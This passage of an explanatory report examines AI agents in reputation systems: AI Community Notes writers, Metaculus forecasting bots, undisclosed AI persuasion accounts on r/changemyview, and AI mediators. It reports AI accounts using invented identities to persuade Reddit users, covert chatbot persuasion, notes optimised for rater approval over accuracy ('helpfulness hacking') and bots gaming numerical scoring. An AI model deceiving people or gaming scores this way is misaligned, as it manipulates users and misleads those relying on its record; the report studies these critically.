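The comparison overstates AI's advantage a bit, however. AI notes succeeded twice as often, but they also received fewer ratings each (about 55, against 81 for human notes). Li and Bakker's results suggest that this was partly because AI notes arrived late, when fewer people were looking. And a note that becomes popular keeps collecting ratings long after X has decided to show it, which makes it seem to have needed more ratings than it did.

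R Street's estimate that AI writers contributed between $577,000 and $3.4 million worth of fact-checking labour is much weaker. It appears to include every AI note, even the 82 percent that X hadn't shown. At the same hourly rate and assumed time per note, the 5,673 notes that the public saw would be worth about $104,000 to $625,000. The low end almost equals R Street's estimate of the value of raters' time spent on unneeded AI notes.

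R Street also projects that another 6,193 AI notes would become Helpful if people rated them. It assumes that notes waiting for ratings are as good as notes that got a verdict. But raters choose what to rate, and they may skip some notes because they don't find them useful. R Street proposes sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. X already does some of this through its notifications for top writers. Doing much more of it would make it harder for new writers, human or AI, to get the ratings they need to build a record.

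All of this assumes that raters have time to spare. If the number of ratings stays roughly fixed, each rating of an AI note leaves one fewer for human notes, and more than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer than the ten ratings they needed. AI writers could also displace human ones in this way, even if no human stopped writing.

### Writing to please the raters

An AI writer's allowance depends on raters' approval, so operators have a strong incentive to train it to win that approval. SpaceXAI does this openly. It trained one version of Grok on notes that people had found helpful, and another to predict whether raters will approve a given note. Its writer can produce up to three drafts from each of two models, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model.

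If raters' approval doesn't perfectly track accuracy, a model that keeps getting better at winning approval will eventually write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". They also worry about bland prose, since the safest way to please everyone is to avoid anything a rater might dislike.

Bridging offers some protection against biased notes, because a note that flatters one side's prejudices will usually annoy the other. It offers much less protection against an error that both sides find plausible, such as an invented detail about an unfamiliar country or a source that doesn't quite support the sentence it's attached to.

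The reasons raters gave in Li and Bakker's study partly fit this concern. Raters were more likely to praise AI notes than human notes for good sources and unbiased language, and less likely to call them argumentative or speculative. But when raters were unhappy with a note, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 percent of the time versus 22.6 percent).

Outside reliability ratings provide some independent evidence on sources. Where Li and Bakker could match a cited website to a rating, AI notes scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting and human notes scored 3.21. People cited posts on X more than four times as often as AI writers did. A reliable source doesn't guarantee a correct note, however. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of Community Notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before AI writers existed.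 The main studies of AI writers measure whether raters liked the notes. Experts could check a random sample of Helpful notes by both kinds of writer to see whether raters' approval is still as good a sign of accuracy as it was in 2024.

SpaceXAI has added one safeguard aimed more directly at accuracy. For posts with pictures or video, its writer compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited page. If a note says a photo is old, the cited page must contain the same photo.

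A similar mistake caused the best-known failure so far. In October 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, so the system worked as designed, but people who could see the draft took screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Raters also rejected other badly outdated AI drafts that CJR found, including one that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, even though he was serving his second term.

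Professional fact-checkers are cautious for similar reasons. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. The fact-checkers saw AI writers as a way to publish more notes faster, but worried about factual errors and wanted people to review the output. Many saw the program as a complement to their own work on harder claims. AI writers also rely on that work, since Reuters, the BBC and Snopes are among the sources they cite most.

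## Metaculus: forecasting bots scored by what happens

Metaculus users estimate the probability of future events, such as OpenAI filing to go public before a certain date. Forecasts are scored against what happens, so a forecaster who argues persuasively for the wrong outcome still loses points, whereas a convincing mistake can do well on Stack Overflow and Community Notes, where other people's votes decide what a contribution earns.

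Scoring still involves some human judgement, because Metaculus staff decide how each question turned out. They cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament. But they work from criteria published with each question, so their decisions depend much less on personal taste than a decision about whether a note is helpful.

The event also happens after the forecast, so nobody can look up the answer. This matters for language models, which may have read about past events in training. Most of the papers claiming that AI matches the best human forecasters tested it on questions that already had answers. Metaculus (2026) distrusts those results because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

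### From a probability to a score

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100 percent scores 0, the maximum. A probability of 80 percent scores −0.22, 60 percent scores −0.51 and 1 percent scores −4.6.

This score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Some plausible scoring rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six, which has about a 17 percent chance. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest forecast of 17 percent would average 0.72 and a forecast of 5 percent would average 0.80, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared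 with −0.54 for the exaggerated one.

Some questions are much easier than others, so Metaculus also compares forecasters with each other. The peer score is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. Suppose one person forecasts 80 percent and three others forecast 60 percent. If the event happens, the first person gets 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 28.8. The other three get about −9.6 each, so the four scores add up to zero.

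If the event doesn't happen, the first person gets 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or −69.3. Departing this far from the group therefore gains points on average only if the event has at least a 71 percent chance of happening. One good result is weak evidence of skill, since a reckless forecaster would also have earned the 28.8.

On ordinary questions, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time the question is open. In bot tournaments, it uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes. Tournaments rank forecasters by the sum of their peer scores on all questions and award prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, which rewards forecasters for answering every question.

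### What Metaculus asks of a bot

Metaculus began running tournaments for bots in July 2024. In spring 2026, outside bot makers competed for $50,000. According to Metaculus' tournament page, *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, bots must forecast with no human in the loop and post a comment explaining their reasoning with every forecast. Each user may enter one bot for prizes. Makers must be willing to share their code or describe how the bot works, and must let Metaculus inspect the code.

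Metaculus forbids human involvement so that it can measure the bot alone, whereas Stack Overflow for Agents is meant to have a person check each post. Metaculus can do without human checks because a bad forecast in a bot tournament harms little except the bot's own score. The limit of one bot per user defends against a small Sybil attack, in which a maker could come close to doubling their winnings by entering two copies of a good bot.

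Makers may change a bot during the season, including the model it runs on, so a season's score can combine the work of two or three different systems. Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots and leaves them unchanged all season, which makes them better for comparing models.

Under the Metaculus competition rules of June 2025, accounts registered as bots can't win prizes outside the bot tournaments unless a contest specifically allows it. People may use AI, provided the final forecast reflects their own decision and understanding. That condition is hard to enforce because a person who studies a model's forecast and agrees with it looks the same as one who copies it without reading it.

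Some contests do admit bots. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten have a yearly contest on Metaculus, and *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) invited them to enter a bot as well as their own account. The prize pool was $10,000, though the announcement didn't specify whether a bot could win any of it. The Metaculus Cup, a general contest held each season, also shows bots and people on one leaderboard.

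Metaculus gives gold medals to the top 1 percent in a tournament, silver to the next 1 percent and bronze to the next 3 percent. Its *Medals FAQ* excludes staff and moderators but has no rule about bots, so it is unclear whether a bot can win a medal.

The site's main product is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In October 2025, Metaculus's general FAQ still said that bots did not count towards this median by default, and that any question where they did would be labelled "Include Bots". A month earlier, lsabor (2025), a contributor to the site's code, had proposed counting bots by default on new questions. Another contributor mentioned 1 January as a possible start date, and a third approved the code but wanted the product team's agreement first. If Metaculus has since made the change, bots now influence the number that most readers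 come for, and not just their own standing on a leaderboard.

### Six seasons against the Pros

Metaculus pays some people with strong records, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to forecast. Since 2024, it has used a team of them as the human benchmark for bots.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 comparison, which included 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 and put the top ten in the bot team. Choosing the team from results on the same 99 questions would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky on them.

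For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
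| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 0.935 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two teams were equally good. Metaculus published a one-sided value of 0.247 for spring, and the table shows double that to match the others. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value.

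A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 82 percent as high as the Pros did. If the Pros gave it 60 percent, the bots would have given it 49 percent. At the spring 2026 score, the bots would have given it just over 59 percent.

An early trend in the results proved misleading. After the fourth quarter of 2024, when the comparison covered 96 questions, Metaculus announced in a post that bots were closing the gap. Readers objected that the improvement was tiny, and the post's author agreed in the comments that the title was "a bit dramatic". The Pros won the next two seasons by wider margins, including a clear win on 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025.

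The jump between that season and spring 2026 is much harder to attribute to luck, because the two intervals don't overlap. Newer models explain part of it. Bot makers also got better at building harnesses, programs that run a model through several rounds of searching and checking before it gives a forecast. Metaculus reports that its best simple bot, which uses one standard prompt, came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

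In the latest comparison, published on 1 December, the ten Pros were ahead of the bot team by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This is the closest result so far, but it is less precise than the spring one. It is compatible with a Pro lead of about 7 points or a bot lead of about 6, so it doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Pooling forecasts seems to help bots more than Pros, perhaps because the Pros could already see and discuss one another's forecasts. In spring the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the three days that the Pros had for each question, so they may have had the advantage of later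 news.

The summer results are also good evidence that a bot's record is useful for choosing forecasters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, nearly 12 points worse than the team of ten chosen by record. Someone who knew only the bots' past scores could have picked a team that did about as well as the Pros from a group that did clearly worse.

Even under this scoring system, some makers found a way to raise their bots' scores on numerical questions without making the bots better informed. Forecasters answer these questions by spreading probability over a range of values. When the answer could only be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivered in a month, these makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers and none in between. People using the site's sliders couldn't do the same. When Metaculus finds such questions, it now converts them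 to a format that removes the advantage. In spring, numerical questions were the only type on which the bot team beat the Pros, by 3.47 points, though there were too few such questions to draw a firm conclusion.

### Why the Pros worked in private

Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots throughout each tournament. The bots answered last, so they could otherwise have submitted the median of the ten Pros' forecasts. Their head-to-head score would then have been exactly 0, which would look like equal skill. The near-zero scores of 2026 are informative only because the bots couldn't copy the Pros.

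A bot could also copy the community prediction, which has an average peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. When designing the series, Metaculus said such a bot "would do extremely well, while not being able to reason", so bot tournaments don't show the community prediction. When a question also appeared in a public contest, Metaculus closed the bot version before revealing the crowd's forecast there.

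Bots can still search the web and may find odds on betting sites. Metaculus tries to ask questions for which a good probability isn't easy to look up, but it can't exclude every useful hint. The Pros could look up the same odds, so this affects what a bot's record shows about its forecasting skill more than it affects the fairness of comparing bots with Pros.

Open contests have weaker protection against copying. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, and many tournaments give extra weight to that period or score only forecasts made during it. These rules make it less useful to copy the prediction once it appears. Anyone can copy it, but a bot can check every question every hour and update its forecast each time.

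Copying does more damage if the copies count in the crowd's forecast. Suppose five people forecast 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent, and ten bots copy the median of 50. Then important news arrives and all five people move to 80 percent. Ten of the 15 forecasts are still at 50, so the median stays there, and bots that copy it again will still forecast 50. Giving recent forecasts more weight doesn't help if the bots keep resubmitting the same number. Leaving bots out of the median prevents this, but it also discards any useful information in the good bots' forecasts.

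Training a bot to imitate the crowd is different from showing it the crowd's current forecast, and may not improve its score. Metaculus automatically tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to the community prediction. On live questions in autumn 2025, the tuned bot averaged 2.76 points per question and the untuned version 4.71, according to Metaculus's review of its own research.

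### Mantic and the Metaculus Cup

The best-known bot competing against people belongs to Mantic, a startup that builds forecasting systems. The bot came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup. By Mantic's account, it then came fourth of 539 in the autumn Cup, ahead of six Pros and higher than any AI had placed before. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it came 17th of 147 in Market Pulse, a contest on company earnings and financial markets.

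Other bots soon overtook Mantic's bot, manticAI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from Preseen, another startup, came third. manticAI was in the top ten. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard on 20 August, before that contest ended. The bot laertes was first, manticAI was fifth, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but anyone could check the leaderboard.

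These placings are less exclusive than they sound. Rankings add up points across questions, and only 42 of the 539 people in the autumn Cup forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so the other 497 had little chance of a high place. One of Metaculus' own bots came 23rd, which is in the top 5 percent of all entrants but slightly below the middle of those 42. Mantic's fourth place was still very good, in roughly the top tenth of the 42.

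A Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. In spring 2026, manticAI finished in the top ten of the Cup and fourth in the bot tournament. But on the 99 questions the Pros answered, it finished behind all ten Pros and eight other bots. Preseen-Chestnut, which came fifth in the spring bot tournament, was 40th in the summer Cup in July.

A longer record reduces the role of luck, but slowly. In the spring bot tournament, the average interval for the top ten bots was about 8.5 points wide after nearly 300 questions, too wide to separate them from one another. Halving that width would take about four times as many questions, almost 1,200. At the spring tournament's pace, that would take four tournament seasons, well over a year, and many makers would have moved to a newer model by then.

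### What a strong record leaves open

The evidence is best for events a few months away. Every question in the spring bot tournament was about events due between January and May 2026. Scott Alexander asked bots from two companies how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave 7 and 8.8 percent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and no one can score them until 2040.

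Alexander didn't accept all of the bots' forecasts. They put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1 and 2.2 percent. He was working for such a treaty and decided that the question was probably outside what the bots were good at. He admitted that this looked bad, since he was rejecting their forecast the first time it seriously challenged his views. Without a record of how the bots had done on comparable questions, he had no good way to tell whether he was right.

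In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test, where the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

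For people, Metaculus partly deals with time horizons by awarding separate medals for questions lasting one, two, five or ten years. This works less well for bots, because a model that makes a ten-year forecast will be long out of use by the time anyone can score it.

The score also covers only a bot's probabilities, not the reasoning it has to publish with them. A bot that is right for bad reasons scores as well as one that understands the subject, at least until those reasons lead it to a wrong forecast. The published reasoning may not even explain the forecast, because Metaculus' own bots forecast each question five times and submit a combination of the results, which no single chain of reasoning produced. Metaculus chooses its Pros for explaining their forecasts clearly as well as for accuracy. A government deciding how to respond to a possible epidemic would need such an explanation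 to know what might change the forecast.

A proper score also doesn't guarantee honesty when the operator has other interests. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believes 80 percent but says 60 like everyone else loses about 9 points on average. That loss is enough to discourage lying for fun, but not lying by an operator who can make money by keeping the better forecast private and trading on it. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months.

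Agreement among the top bots is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them run on the same model. The ten best-placed outside bots whose makers answered the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Some makers try to reduce this problem. For example, nostreambot includes Grok partly because Grok's errors tend to differ from those of the other models.

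Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models too. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, made forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. The human benchmark therefore rises as models improve, and a bot that ties with the Pros is matching forecasters, some of whom have consulted the same models.

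## Debate and deliberation: undisclosed AI accounts and AI mediators

Debate forums rarely have an outcome to score arguments against. On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, members instead earn credit by persuading someone. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or modify that opinion, the poster can give the reply's author a delta (∆, the mathematical symbol for change). An account's delta count appears beside its username, so readers can see how often its replies have changed someone's mind.

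In April 2025, the community's moderators revealed that AI accounts had been earning deltas for months.

### A secret experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich had run the accounts since November 2024 without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit. The community's rules forbid AI-generated comments, and none of the accounts disclosed that it was using AI, unlike TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia. The researchers described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

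Their software first picked new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about recent events. It then randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the generic method, the models saw only the post. In the personalized method, they also received a profile of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.

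The software generated 16 replies to each post, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. According to the draft, a researcher read every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted.

That check let through several invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to instructions published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers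 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### How the accounts compared with people

The draft reports how often a reply earned a delta:

| Author of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The personalized replies ranked in the 98th percentile even among experts, whom the researchers defined as active members with at least 30 deltas. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's general reputation score. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody on the forum suggested that an AI had written the comments.

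Profiling people made little or no difference, since generic replies did almost as well. Training a model on comments that had earned deltas seems to have made its replies less persuasive, perhaps because it copied the habits of human commenters, who usually fail to change the poster's mind.

The size of the AI's lead is uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. This would have raised the AI's success rate if people open to persuasion were more likely to leave their posts up, and the draft doesn't specify whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* lists deleted posts, other bots and the workings of the delta system among the things the study failed to control for.

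A rough check suggests the lead would remain. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 percent. That is still almost three times the human rate, although the comment total presumably includes follow-up replies, which the human rate doesn't count separately.

The AI's lead is harder to interpret, because the draft doesn't separate replies that relied on an invented identity from replies that relied on argument. An honest person with no experience of sexual assault or of working in a shelter could not have written some of these comments, so some of the AI's success may have come from lying.

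### The complaint and the withdrawn paper

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

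The second argument has some merit, because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. But the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone. The larger persuasion studies published in 2026 also used volunteers.

The university at first defended the study, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. However, its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and, 404 Media reports, had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch later confirmed that the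 researchers hadn't followed it. According to Pursuit, they had also switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without seeking new approval.

The lead researcher received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologized again and permanently stopped using the data. A data protection official told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

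The bans were no deterrent because the accounts existed for a temporary experiment, and their deltas and karma had no further use by the time Reddit removed them. The researchers lost their paper and some of their professional standing, but only because the moderators could trace the accounts to a university with a complaints procedure. Someone running the same software for a political campaign would have lost only the accounts.

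Members may also have lost trust in the forum. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked in a comment quoted by Retraction Watch whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

### Winning an argument without being right

A delta shows that one person found a reply convincing, but not that their new opinion is better than the old one. This is a particular problem on r/changemyview because every direct reply must challenge the poster's view, even when the view is correct.

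Suppose 100 posters are right about something and another 100 are wrong. An account that argues only for what it believes replies to the 100 who are wrong, persuades 18 percent of them and earns 18 deltas. An account that will argue for anything replies to all 200 and persuades the same share. Its 36 deltas make its record look twice as good, even though it earned half of them by talking people out of a correct opinion.

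Many posts on the forum are about values, where there may be no correct answer and it is more reasonable to reward persuasion. On factual questions, true claims should also have some advantage, because good evidence for them is easier to find and other members can point out mistakes. The size of that advantage depends on how well people can tell good claims from bad ones during an argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

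| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Coaching for 43 of them consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still fell short by about 4 points.

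A fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also get people to act. The AI asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

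Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. With just 13 groups, that difference is weak evidence by itself, but participants also seemed unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had made things up.

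This is a problem for any score based on persuasion, because an agent could earn more deltas by making more claims, true or not. A reader who spent three minutes checking each of 37 claims would need almost two hours. In a public forum, unlike in these private conversations, other members can read the thread and object, but they face the same volume of claims, usually across many threads. The AI models also ranged from more accurate than the people to far less accurate, and a reader couldn't tell from a delta count which kind they were dealing with.

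The changes of mind mostly didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Posters on r/changemyview may keep their new opinions longer, since they chose the subject and asked for the argument. If they don't, a delta stays on a commenter's record after the poster's opinion has reverted, whether the commenter is an AI or a human.

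### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to find its own opportunities to raise a topic. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for several weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and, at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the same policy.

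The single open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of hints. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, that is a shift of 21 percentage points compared with 1, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never saw a mention. Even among people who received at least one hint, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, and those whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A typical hint was 54 words long, compared with 212 words about basic income in the open conversation, which fits Hackenburg's finding that volume matters.

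Users in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that tried this on its customers would therefore lose some goodwill for a very small effect. But Velez and colleagues deliberately used a restrained instruction, and a model trained to persuade might have a larger effect.

The stealth result is reassuring about chatbots, but much less so about debate forums. A persuader doesn't have to wait for an opening on r/changemyview, where every post is a request for an argument. The Zurich accounts tried to persuade people openly while hiding that they were AI, so their situation was much closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of hints. A community whose members come to have their minds changed is unusually exposed to an undisclosed agent that is good at persuasion.

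### An AI that mediates

An AI can also help with a debate without taking a side. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help groups find a position they can share. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people can reach legitimate agreement by exchanging reasons as equals. The machine does not argue for a position of its own and earns no reputation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

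Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible statements for the group. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winning draft.

The rule favours a draft that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Suppose that in a group of five, two people would rank the drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and the fifth would rank them B, A, C. Only one person likes B best, but the second pair and the fifth person prefer it to A, so it would beat A by three votes to two. It would beat C by the same margin, so the machine would choose B as the compromise.

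The members then write criticisms of the winning draft. The first model uses these criticisms and the original opinions to write revised statements, which the second model ranks in the same way. Finally, the members themselves vote between statements. The criticism stage matters most to minorities. If three of the five had put A first, A would have won the first round regardless of the other two, whose best chance of changing the text would be to explain what was wrong with it. Community Notes is stricter, because it shows a note only after people with different viewpoints approve it.

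The trials involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Some groups compared the machine's statements with statements by human mediators who had read the same opinions. Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the machine's statements and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, but groups whose members only shared their opinions were not.

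People liked the statements and their views moved closer together, but neither result shows that the statements were right. The designers trained the machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings", so it has the same weakness as an AI writer trained to please raters on Community Notes. If all five members share a false belief, the statement they approve of most will probably contain it. The risk is smaller when people disagree about values, which is when a mediator is most useful.

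*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, participants write to the software rather than to each other. They might agree on a statement without ever having to answer a neighbour's objection or admit a mistake in person. That hardly matters if the purpose of a citizens' meeting is to produce a text, but it matters a great deal if citizens are meant to learn to govern together. The trial can't resolve this, because its comparison groups didn't hold a full discussion with each other either.

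There is also little evidence from outside the original trials. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that people have proposed and demonstrated many uses of language models in deliberation, but relatively few studies have tested whether they work. The closest thing to AI mediation in everyday use is probably X's Collaborative Notes, though its contributors are improving a correction for millions of readers rather than a position of their own.

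A mediator doesn't need a reputation score the way a debater does, because the group can judge each statement and reject it. But its operator still has some influence, because small choices of wording can tilt a compromise, and members who see only the winning draft can't know what the alternatives were. People would have good reason to want a record of how a mediator had treated minorities in previous groups. This record would describe the system and its operator, and wouldn't need to give the system any standing as a participant.

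### LessWrong and the person who vouches

LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, also lets AI agents assist with a discussion, normally without taking part in their own right. Authors can share a draft with an agent in the site's editor, and the agent can then comment, suggest changes or insert text. The site's rules for publishing text depend on whether a person or an agent wrote it.

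LessWrong's first policy on AI writing asked established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and to vouch for everything in it. New users could not submit AI text. The updated policy requires text that a model wrote or substantially revised to go in a visibly separate block that names the model. Light editing and help with research are exempt. Software scores each new post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, a check that now applies to established users as well as new ones.

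The update's stated reason is that an essay is a form of testimony. Readers want to know what its author believes and why, and they may ask why the author is so confident. If a model wrote the sentence in question, the author may be unable to answer, or may not even agree with it. A forecast or a piece of code can be useful whoever produced it, but a claim of personal experience, such as the Zurich accounts' "I work at a domestic violence shelter," is evidence only if the author had that experience.

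Some authors find it hard to tell which posts the rule covers. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, commented that it seemed to cover several popular posts that models had substantially helped to write. Nanda said that readers would have dismissed these posts as low-quality AI text if they had been labelled, and that he would probably have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The site's staff replied that the posts were fine and that their detection software had given them a score of zero. In practice, then, enforcement depends on what the staff and their software notice, and someone who edits AI text skilfully has more freedom than the rule's wording suggests.

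The staff also found that a good record didn't make people reliable judges of their own AI-assisted writing. One of them wrote that users with high karma, the site's score based on readers' votes, had wrongly believed that they stood behind such text, less often than new users but "still too frequently". High karma was better evidence that these people could write well on their own than that they would check a model's work carefully.

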